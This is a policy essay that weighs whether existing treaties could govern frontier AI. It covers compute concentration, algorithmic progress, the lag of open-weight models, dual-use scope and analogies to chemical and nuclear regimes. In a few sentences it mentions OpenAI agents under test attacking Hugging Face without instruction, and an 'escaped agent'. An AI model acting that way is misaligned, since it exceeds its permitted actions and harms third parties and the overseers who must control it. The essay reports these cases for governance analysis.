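The 2024 study put Nvidia's share at over 90 per cent, but it counted only graphics processors for data centres. That excluded Google's accelerators, which are a different type of chip, so the lower figure in the table does not show that Nvidia's share has fallen. Ownership is becoming more concentrated, as the same five companies held only 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024.

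The companies that train the leading models are also few. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at just over 15 million, so their share was roughly 40 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so a regulator could also reach them through the companies they rent from.

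The remaining chips are more scattered. Epoch AI's *FAQ* counts dozens of smaller cloud companies and attributes about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 to projects backed by governments outside the United States. China also has a small chip supply chain of its own. By 2023 a Chinese factory had made a fairly advanced chip for Huawei's phones, despite American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

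### Chips are easy to count and models are easy to copy

A large group of AI chips is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The chips need buildings, power lines and permits, and most of the buildings are visible from the air. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the source of this example, calls this detectability. It also calls chips excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwelcome user, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Chips are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second.

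Although AI chips can be counted, companies do not disclose exact sales of most of them, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so researchers have to estimate sales from revenue. Their estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A treaty on AI hardware would need regular reports from governments, as the ozone treaty has, before anyone could enforce a limit.

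Counting chips also reveals little about how they are used. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether it is being used to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos. The owner would have to report that or let someone check.

Governments have much less control over information than over hardware. In the 1970s the United States tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method. A model's weights are easier to protect than a published idea, because a company can keep them on its own servers, but a thief needs to succeed only once. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, whereas a few dozen may be enough to run one copy. Controls on training hardware would therefore do little to stop people from running a model whose weights had already leaked.

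### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same result with less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as a yearly factor. If the factor is 3, a model that needed 9 units of compute two years ago needs 1 unit today. Published estimates of the factor vary widely.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | Uncertainty |
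|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Compute needed to predict text equally well, using models from 2012–2023 | 1.5 to 64 times |
| 6 times | Compute needed for the same score on a scale that combines many tests | 2 to 50 times |
| 16 to 60 times | Compute needed to match a test score that an earlier model had already reached, 2023–2025 | 2 to 200 times, around a forecast of 20 times for the next year |

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper fitted a statistical model to the size, training data and accuracy of past systems, and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. It considered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The estimate of 6 times comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It uses test scores, which also capture some of the gains from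 post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

MIRI, a research institute that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, used a different method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of test scores, it recorded every model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60-fold.

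MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it measures catch-up, and copying is easier than discovery. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the original, which had to exist before it could be copied. A limit that bound the leading developers would therefore also slow some of their imitators.

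All three estimates also suffer from sparse data. GPT-5 matched the test results of xAI's Grok 4 a month after its release, with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison would give an implausible gain of 5¹², or 244 million times, a year. Developers may also train models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's article offers a guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the guess might change from day to day.

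### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, the same capability will take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in three years. If the factor is 6, it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The table converts these figures into hardware, assuming that training lasts 90 days and that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws about 1.3 kilowatts.

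| | Today | In three years, at 3 times a year | In three years, at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| H100 chips | 32,000 | 1,200 | 150 |
| Power before cooling | 41 megawatts | 1.5 megawatts | 0.2 megawatts |
| Clusters of this size that 15 million H100s could form | 470 | 12,600 | 100,000 |

A company that needs 32,000 chips has to build or rent a very large data centre, but one that needs 150 could put them in an ordinary office building. If companies needed only 150, an inspectorate would have to watch a hundred thousand possible clusters instead of a few hundred.

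The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with the capability in the example takes ten times that much compute today. The requirement would drop below the threshold after about 25 months if it fell threefold each year, or 15 months if it fell sixfold. European officials can lower the threshold or designate a model below it, but they would have to notice the problem first. A treaty with the same threshold would be harder to adjust if changing it required ratification.

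Some models already fall below compute thresholds that would cover older, less capable ones. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and the model scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to data that Epoch AI published in May 2026. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP 21 months later and scored 133. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, set to catch models as capable as GPT-4, would have missed DeepSeek-V3. Between the two models, training compute fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, even though the later one was more capable.

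Lowering the threshold, however, would cover more harmless old models and require more small companies and universities to comply. A limit of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP would cover the lower-compute model in the example, but it would also cover Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. That model took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored only 113.

### The open-weight lag

A developer can also spread a capability by publishing a model's weights, so that nobody else has to train it. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day, its researchers found the latest date on which the best open-weight model now available would have at least matched the leading model. They counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical re-samplings of the scores. If they had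 required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

The true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers could not prepare them for, and *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four to seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. That model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet distributed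 and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

These estimates differ by a few months, which matters to a company trying to fix its software in time but hardly matters for a treaty with a two-year negotiating mandate. AISI also points out that developers cannot recall copies of a model once it is published. Users can remove its safeguards and run it on private machines.

### How much time hardware controls buy

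Critics argue that hardware controls only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe an access effect, in which more people can afford to reach a given level of performance each year. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips add to the effect of better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's compute to catch the same capability. It also warns that progress could speed up as AI systems take over more of the research.

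Supporters reply that the most dangerous systems will still need the largest clusters. This view also draws on Pilz and colleagues. An algorithm that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the leader train a better one, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The leader usually has more money to spend, too. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. New dangers should therefore appear first in the models of a few large companies, where a regulator can look for them.

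Some experimental evidence supports the supporters' view. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that in very small training runs, the transformer, a modern design, was 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced. In runs 30 times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. If that pattern holds, algorithmic progress helps large developers more than small ones. But the researchers extrapolated to training runs about 100,000 times larger than their largest experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that the most important past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop, though smaller developers could copy them afterwards.

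Which view is right depends on the danger. In a military contest, last year's model matters less once the other side has a better one, so controlling the largest clusters would remain useful. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would be just as dangerous after better models appeared. Defenders can use stronger models to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in biology. Hardware controls would therefore only delay biological misuse.

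How long chip controls can delay a group depends heavily on what happens to the weights. Consider a group with a hundredth of the leader's compute and no prospect of getting more. If it has to train its own model, it needs about four years to catch up if the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, and two and a half years if it falls by a factor of 6. At MIRI's catch-up rates, it needs between 13 and 20 months. If another company publishes the weights of an equally good model after four months, the group needs only enough hardware to run it. The delay from chip controls would last much longer if governments also restricted the publication of weights and companies protected them from theft.

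### Why HFCs were easier

A fairly small number of companies produced most HFCs, much as a few companies make AI chips. But a tonne of HFC-134a causes the same warming whichever plant makes it and whatever year it leaks, so parties can use the same warming value for decades. If the warming caused by each tonne of HFCs had grown at the lowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, 100 tonnes released in 2019 would have caused as much warming as 2,700 tonnes released in 2016. A limit in tonnes would have become nearly useless before most countries had to comply with it.

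Smuggling also works differently. A gas smuggler needs a steady supply from a factory, because each illegal cylinder fills only a few air conditioners. Customs officers would therefore do a great deal for the climate by intercepting nine cylinders out of ten. The same success rate would achieve very little against stolen model weights, because a single copy can supply everyone who wants it.

### Scores for now and for 2029

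As of late November 2026, frontier AI partly meets the condition that there be something countable to control and that few parties hold it. Training the newest models requires hardware that governments could count and that a few companies control. Finished models do not meet the condition, because their weights are easy to copy and open-weight versions follow within months.

| What a treaty would control | Late 2026 | Expected in late 2029 |
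|---|---|---|
| Training of the most capable models of the day | Met | Probably still met |
| Access to a model with the abilities of today's best | Partly met, until an open-weight model catches up | Not met |

The expected scores for 2029 are based on the assumption that algorithms keep improving at least threefold each year and that companies keep publishing weights. An agreement to stop publishing the most capable models would improve the outlook for access, but it would sacrifice benefits of open models such as private hosting and independent research. The outlook for training would worsen if developers learned to spread one training run across many small sites, or if China built a large chip industry outside the present supply chain.

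## Breadth of use and the problem of defining what is controlled

Negotiators have to define what a treaty covers. They could describe AI chips by their technical features, but much of the danger depends on how people use the models that run on those chips, and people use the same model for many kinds of work. Diplomats usually call this problem "dual use". The phrase has at least three meanings, and each creates a different difficulty in drafting a rule.

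### Three meanings of dual use

In arms control, a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. The Conversation gives the example of industrial and farming technologies that can also help make chemical weapons. A government worried about this kind of dual use mainly asks who the buyer is. It might let a company sell a precision lathe to a car factory but not to a missile factory.

In biology, dual use often means that the same knowledge can help or harm people, whoever holds it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* traces this meaning to the early 2000s, after Australian researchers accidentally created a highly lethal mousepox virus. An equally lethal human virus would be a poor military weapon, because an army could not control it after releasing it, but that might not deter an apocalyptic cult. Checking whether a buyer is a soldier would therefore miss much of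 the danger. Reports by the US National Academies in 2004 and 2017 rejected export controls for dual-use research in the life sciences.

The phrase can also refer to a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, that is useful in almost every sector. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) cites research suggesting that applications built on large AI models could help with about half of the tasks in the economy. A limit on such a technology affects hospitals and banks even if it is intended only for armies.

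Frontier AI is dual-use in all three ways. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, points out that a model trained to help doctors with diagnosis could be adapted to sort the wounded on a battlefield, and that a system for planning commercial deliveries could plan military supplies. A model that helps developers find and fix software flaws can also help thieves find them. Companies in almost every industry also use these models for work unrelated to weapons or crime.

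HFCs also have many uses, but their harm does not depend on the use, so the negotiators in Kigali could limit the gases without considering their purpose, apart from a few exemptions. A rule on AI will restrict a great deal of harmless work unless it distinguishes between uses, which requires someone to find out what users are doing.

### Four ways to define scope

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A drug company uses it to suggest new medicines, a software firm uses it to write code, and an army uses it to plan operations. Negotiators could try to cover the model with any of four kinds of rule.

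| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list that names the model | All three uses, harmful or not | The next model, and altered copies of this one |
| A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | All three uses, harmful or not | A smaller model specialised in hacking or poisons |
| A test of hacking ability | All three uses, if the model passes | Skills the model gains later, and dangers nobody tests for |
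| A ban on certain purposes | Only the banned uses | Accidents, and banned uses that nobody detects |

The Kigali annex is a closed list of 18 gases, each of which a laboratory can identify by its molecular structure. An AI model is harder to identify because further training changes its weights. If an army trained its copy of a listed model on old war plans, an inspector would find that the copy no longer matched the original. The parties could also list anything derived from the model, but then they would have to prove where a suspicious model came from.

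A list can name uses instead. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes. Such a list would not restrict the drug company, but it would cover only the abuses that negotiators had thought of.

A training threshold is easier to keep general because it covers new models without naming them. But it becomes less useful as algorithms improve, and even an up-to-date threshold cannot distinguish a model used for medicine from one used for war planning. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, nevertheless defends thresholds for a limited purpose. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Each side would have warning that the other was training a powerful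 model, but neither would treat the threshold as a measure of what the model could do. That seems a sensible use, though the parties would still have to decide separately what to prohibit.

A capability test is closer to the harm. The parties might cover any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. But if the model in the example passed this test because it was good at coding, the rule would also cover the drug company's work. If it failed, the rule would not cover the army's work, even if the model gave disastrous military advice. The parties could add a test for each danger, but they would then have to argue longer about which dangers to include.

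A model's capabilities may also change after testing. Hickey notes that governments would be unsure what a rival's model could do after further training on specialised data. Developers can also connect models to other software, so a model that passed a safety test in March could become dangerous in June because someone gave it better tools. A judge would then have to decide whether the original developer, the toolmaker or the user had broken the rule.

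The remaining approach is the general-purpose criterion. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention applies a similar criterion to biological agents and toxins.

This wording covers even ordinary chemicals that people misuse. Chlorine has many industrial uses and is not on the convention's schedules, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

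A ban on harmful purposes could let the drug company in the example use the model and still prohibit a terrorist from using it to design a poison. Such a ban would be harder to apply to the army. The chemical convention permits military purposes that do not depend on toxicity, so an army may store poisonous rocket fuel. A similar exemption for military uses that do not depend on a model's abilities would exempt almost nothing, because those abilities are the reason for using it. Negotiators would have to agree on which military purposes to forbid, which they have not done even for autonomous weapons.

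A purpose-based ban is also poorly suited to loss of control, since nobody may have intended the harm. OpenAI's purpose in July 2026 was to test its agents, and it did not ask them to attack Hugging Face. A treaty meant to prevent such attacks would need to require precautions, such as secure isolation, even from developers with legitimate aims.

### The example of the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a technology with many uses can be regulated. The chemical industry supplies farms, hospitals and factories everywhere, yet governments agreed on a ban that reaches into it. They combined a broad prohibition with a much narrower system of inspection.

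Phosgene shows how the convention's purpose-based ban and its schedules work together. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The ban applies to all phosgene, but the OPCW cannot watch every chemical, so it uses the schedules to decide where to concentrate. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, which can include chemicals that companies make in large commercial quantities, according to NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention. Governments declare the plants that make large amounts, and inspectors can visit them. If an operator says its plant supplies a plastics factory, but the plant makes ten times as much phosgene as the factory could use, the stated purpose is hard to believe.

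Rules are much stricter for Schedule 1, which includes sarin and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and WTO's *International export regulations and control* states that it may transfer them only to other parties. Verification also extends to plants making certain unscheduled organic chemicals, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*.

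A party that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection. The OPCW can also investigate an alleged attack and send samples from the site or victims to a network of approved laboratories, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Some of these tools have a plausible counterpart for AI.

| Tool in the chemical convention | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Ban based on purpose | Possible to draft, but governments disagree about military purposes |
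| Check that types and quantities fit the stated purpose | Weak for computing power, and almost none for finished models |
| Schedules that direct inspectors to the riskiest items | Large training runs or tested capabilities, with frequent revision |
| Declarations by governments | Declarations of chips, data centres and large training runs |
| Inspections of industrial sites | Counts of chips and checks of computer records |
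| Laboratory analysis after an alleged attack | Examination of usage records, if the user kept them |

The most serious gap is that quantity does not reveal an AI model's purpose. A few grams of ricin might be for medical research, but a warehouse full of it could not be. The same copy of an AI model can help design medicines and plan an attack, so an inspector learns nothing about its purpose by counting copies. The amount of computing power in use gives only slightly more information. Records of what users asked would be much better evidence. A company may keep those records for customers who use its model online, but it has none from people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

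AI inspections would also expose more than chemical inspections do. The chemical convention has an annex to protect trade secrets and national security information, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*. States could accept that protection more easily because chemical weapons have a narrow military role. A visit to a pesticide factory reveals little about an army's aircraft or communications. Daley points out that a single computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors checking one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which facilities its military relies on.

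Researchers are working on ways to prove a limited fact about a computer's activity without revealing the rest. Daley cites a method that measures and reduces how much other information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he cautions that it has not been shown to work across a whole treaty system against a hostile government. Even if the method worked for counting computation, establishing what the computation was for would require revealing something about its content.

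The Biological Weapons Convention is a purpose-based ban that lacks good evidence of purpose. It permits peaceful and defensive research, but Lentzos, in *Dual use in biology and biomedicine*, explains that permitted and prohibited work can be hard to tell apart in basic research because scientists use the same techniques for both. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The convention still has no standing system of international verification, which Daley attributes partly to the technology and partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The ban still has value because it makes such weapons illegal, but governments cannot easily tell who is obeying it.

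AI falls somewhere between these two cases. Its largest data centres are as visible as chemical plants, but the work inside them is as ambiguous as work in a biology laboratory. The chemical convention shows that a treaty can govern a technology with many uses if its parties agree on a forbidden purpose and can find physical evidence of it. Neither condition yet holds for most uses of frontier AI.

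Article II of the existing convention applies to toxic chemicals regardless of their origin or method of production, so a nerve agent that an AI model helped to invent is as illegal as any other. The model itself falls outside the convention's ban on equipment "specifically designed" for use directly in connection with chemical munitions, because a general-purpose model is not designed for that use.

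### Many partial claims and no mandate for the whole

Several existing regimes would have good reason to deal with some uses of the model in the example. The chemical and biological weapons conventions are relevant when someone uses it to design a poison or a pathogen. Rules on cybercrime apply when someone uses its code to rob a bank, and the law of war applies when the army follows its plans. None of these regimes has a mandate over all the model's uses.

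Overlap between treaties can work well. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the chemical and biological conventions both prohibit toxins such as ricin as weapons. A state gains nothing by choosing between them, because both forbid the same thing. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI governance to develop as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Different groups of states could then address different problems without waiting for a general treaty. Carnegie lists the drawbacks as gaps, duplicated work and forum shopping, in which a government chooses whichever institution suits it best.

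For frontier AI, the gaps are likely to matter most where a remedy affects the whole model. The chemical weapons regime might persuade a developer to make its model refuse questions about nerve agents. But protecting the weights from theft, or delaying a model that its developer cannot control, would reduce several dangers at once and burden every lawful user. A body responsible only for chemical weapons or only for cybercrime would struggle to justify demanding either measure, and each might reasonably leave it to the others.

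Governments could fill the gap with a framework convention, which sets out broad aims and leaves most of the detail to later protocols, as the Vienna Convention did for the ozone layer. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations on issues where states already agree. They warn that a convention without strong obligations could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. Their hybrid would let negotiators postpone the hardest definitions, but it would be a new treaty, with the difficulties that states hope to avoid by using an existing one.

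### The score for scope

As of late November 2026, frontier AI as a whole does not meet the condition of definable scope. A judge could apply a list or a training threshold, but neither would separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones. A ban on harmful purposes would do so in principle, but governments have not agreed on which purposes to ban and often could not verify them. Narrower rules, such as a duty to declare large training runs or a ban on using any model to develop a chemical weapon, partly meet the condition.

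Governments have narrowed a treaty's scope before because they could not reliably identify an activity it would have covered. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. This exclusion made agreement possible, but it also allowed both countries to keep testing underground.

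A technology can also become easier to classify. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same launch sites and boosters for space flights and nuclear missiles, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had developed along different lines, so American intelligence could tell them apart and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. The score for AI would improve if armed forces moved their most dangerous systems onto separate models and hardware that outsiders could recognise, or if the main powers agreed on a short list of forbidden military uses and on the records each would keep to show compliance. The condition would be harder to meet if armies and intelligence agencies used the same commercial models more widely.

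## Whether any existing treaty could take on frontier AI as a whole

Frontier AI as a whole does not fully meet any of the five conditions on the problem itself. This suggests that no existing regime could host it. The argument has seven steps:

1. The leading states would lose more through restraint than they are willing to lose.
2. Frontier AI changes faster than existing treaties can revise their rules.
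3. Governments agree that frontier AI has some dangerous capabilities, but not on how likely a catastrophe is.
4. Governments can count the hardware that companies use for training, but they cannot keep finished models in a few hands.
5. No available definition separates dangerous uses of frontier AI from ordinary ones.
6. An existing regime can host a problem only if the problem at least partly meets all five conditions.
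7. Therefore no existing regime can host frontier AI as a whole.

The facts about cost, pace and scope are enough to support the conclusion, because frontier AI does not meet those conditions even in part. The sixth step is the weakest because it generalises from very few cases, one of which counts against it. Marine geoengineering fails the condition on pace, yet the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment on it and still issue research rules for it. Those rules bind nobody, so the case suggests a weaker version of the sixth step, in which a regime is unlikely to bind the states that matter if the problem fails several conditions. The conclusion is then that success is unlikely, not impossible.

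### Obstacles a new treaty would share

A new treaty would face the same reluctance from the leading states and the same division among experts, and finished models would be just as easy to copy. Most of the argument against extending an existing treaty therefore applies to any agreement on frontier AI as a whole, and gives no reason to prefer a new treaty.

| Obstacle | Would a new treaty face it? | What could an old treaty add? |
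|---|---|---|
| Restraint costs the leading states too much | Yes | A consensus rule that gives every reluctant member a veto |
| AI changes too fast | Partly, because drafters could provide for quicker revision | Procedures that take a year or more |
| Experts disagree about the danger | Yes | Advisers who specialise in another subject |
| People can copy finished models | Yes | Little |
| Dangerous uses are hard to define | Yes | A mandate that covers only some uses |
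| The tools, members or decision rule are wrong | Only if negotiators design it badly | All of these, from the start |

A new treaty could do much to ease only one of the five problems, the pace of AI. The treaty's drafters could let a technical body change a limit within weeks, if governments were willing to delegate that power. They could also choose a better decision rule than consensus, but they could not make the United States or China join.

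A new treaty would also lack advantages that an existing one has, such as a secretariat, trained staff and states that have already ratified it. If an existing treaty suited frontier AI, these would be good reasons to use it, even for such a difficult problem. The case against attachment therefore depends mainly on whether a suitable treaty exists.

### Four candidate hosts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a Framework Convention on AI. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main global trade agreements, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards. The table shows how each scores against the three conditions on fit.

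| Candidate | Shared cause or negative spillover | Tools that act on the causes | Mandate, membership and decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Not met: nuclear cooperation adds little to AI risk | Not met: inspectors account for nuclear material | Partly met: the United States and China are members, but the mandate is nuclear |
| Framework Convention on AI | Met: it covers the same technology | Partly met: it requires risk assessments but has no inspectors | Not met: China is outside, defence is excluded and every party must accept an amendment |
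| WTO | Partly met: free trade in chips helps AI spread | Not met: its rules limit trade barriers, not dangerous technology | Not met: the mandate is trade, and one member can block new rules |
| ITU | Not met: better networks widen access to AI but do not make models dangerous | Not met: it mostly writes voluntary standards | Partly met: nearly every state is a member, but the mandate is telecommunications |

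People who mention the IAEA in debates about AI usually want to create a similar agency rather than extend the IAEA's own role to AI. In spring 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed a new agency, an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, distinguishes adapting an existing body, such as by adding an AI committee to the G20 group of large economies, from building a new body modelled on an existing one. The review warns that proposals based on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much international politics has changed. States now tend to extend old rules or adapt old institutions rather than create new ones.

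A successful nuclear inspection is some evidence that inspectors could check other dangerous technology, but not that the IAEA should do it. A new agency modeled on the IAEA would need its own treaty and ratifications, so it would face the same obstacles as any other new agreement.

To use the IAEA itself, governments would have to extend a statute written for atomic energy and give the agency new inspection rights. Most of its inspection rights come from agreements that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, so the treaty does not require them to accept inspections, though both have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. The agency therefore has the least authority over the two states that lead in frontier AI. Adding AI to its statute would not change that unless both accepted inspectors in their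 data centres.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and cameras might work in a data centre, and its staff know how to handle confidential information. But inspectors who measure uranium and plutonium are not trained to tell whether a cluster of chips is running a banned training programme. An amendment to the agency's statute needs approval by two-thirds of the members voting at the General Conference and ratification by two-thirds of all members, after which it binds all of them. That is better than a consensus rule, but it can still be extremely slow. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the agency's board had not taken effect 25 years later.

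The IAEA also has no close equivalent of the HFC problem. It promotes nuclear power, which some AI companies want for their data centres, so its success might slightly speed up AI development. But those companies also buy electricity from gas, wind and solar plants, and they would probably train much the same models if the IAEA promoted fewer reactors.

### A convention that covers AI but excludes defence

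The Council of Europe's AI convention is the existing treaty closest in subject to frontier AI. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop or use AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it had none by the middle of 2025. Even many ratifications would not remove its main defects as a treaty for governing frontier AI.

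Article 3 places national defence outside the convention and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these comply with international law. A government could therefore ratify the convention and still let an AI system plan attacks. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the model was unreleased, lawyers could argue about whether the research exemption would cover a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

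Private companies develop most frontier AI, and the convention lets each government either apply the convention's duties to them directly or address the risks through other suitable measures. Governments must make sure that someone assesses risks and keeps records, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties are useful, so the convention partly meets the condition on tools, but no international inspector checks whether a government's assessment is right.

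China did not take part in the negotiations and could join only if invited with the consent of every party. Every party must also accept an amendment before it takes effect, so even a small country could stop the others from extending the convention to military AI.

The convention could have a mild negative spillover of its own. To protect users' privacy against surveillance, a government might forbid companies to keep records of what users ask their models. Investigators would then find it harder to identify someone who had used a model to plan an attack. The convention does not require such a strict rule, and a government could allow short-term records with good safeguards. Still, a joint regime could help resolve this kind of conflict, because the same negotiators would have to consider both effects.

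### Trade and telecommunications

Trade rules come closer than nuclear rules to creating an HFC-style spillover. Under the WTO's Information Technology Agreement of 1996, many governments removed tariffs on computers and chips. Cheaper hardware makes it easier to train powerful models, so cooperation on trade adds to the problem that an AI treaty would try to limit. Limits on AI hardware would in turn interfere with trade.

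This spillover is much weaker than the one between ozone and climate. Companies would still buy AI chips if tariffs raised the price somewhat, because they expect to earn far more from the models.

The WTO's tools are also designed to keep markets open. In December 2022 China used them to challenge American export controls on chips, which the United States defended as a matter of national security. WTO rules allow exceptions for security, but they do not require anyone to restrict a dangerous product. A separate AI treaty could use trade bans as a penalty, as the Kigali Amendment does, without being run by the WTO.

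WTO members normally decide by consensus. They adopted the first amendment to the organisation's core agreements, on access to medicines, in 2005, and it took effect in 2017. Enforcement has also weakened. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so a state that lost a dispute over AI could leave the case unresolved by appealing.

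The International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865 and includes nearly every country. Its rules on radio frequencies bind governments, but companies can ignore most of its technical standards. It could usefully agree on a common format for reporting AI incidents, but it could not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Better networks let more people reach a model and give an escaped agent more places to go. But few people would accept worse telecommunications as a way of limiting AI, so governments would have little to bargain over in a joint regime.

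Governments have already argued over whether the ITU should take on new digital problems. When they met in Dubai in 2012 to revise its telecommunications regulations, 89 states signed the new text but 55 did not, including the United States, which feared that the rules would give governments more control over the internet. According to the Carnegie Endowment, elections for the ITU's leadership have become more contentious as the American, European and Chinese approaches to the internet have diverged. A proposal to regulate frontier AI there would probably reopen the same dispute with more at stake.

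Most of frontier AI's growth comes from commercial investment and national rivalry, and would continue even if all four bodies closed. Their members would therefore not be correcting a side effect of their own cooperation, as the governments that met in Kigali were.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, have set up a bilateral dialogue instead. After Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the countries would hold formal talks on AI, according to the South China Morning Post. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held the first session in September as part of their existing trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session and also lead the trade talks.

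When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they had agreed to continue the dialogue, to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese statements still refer to AI.

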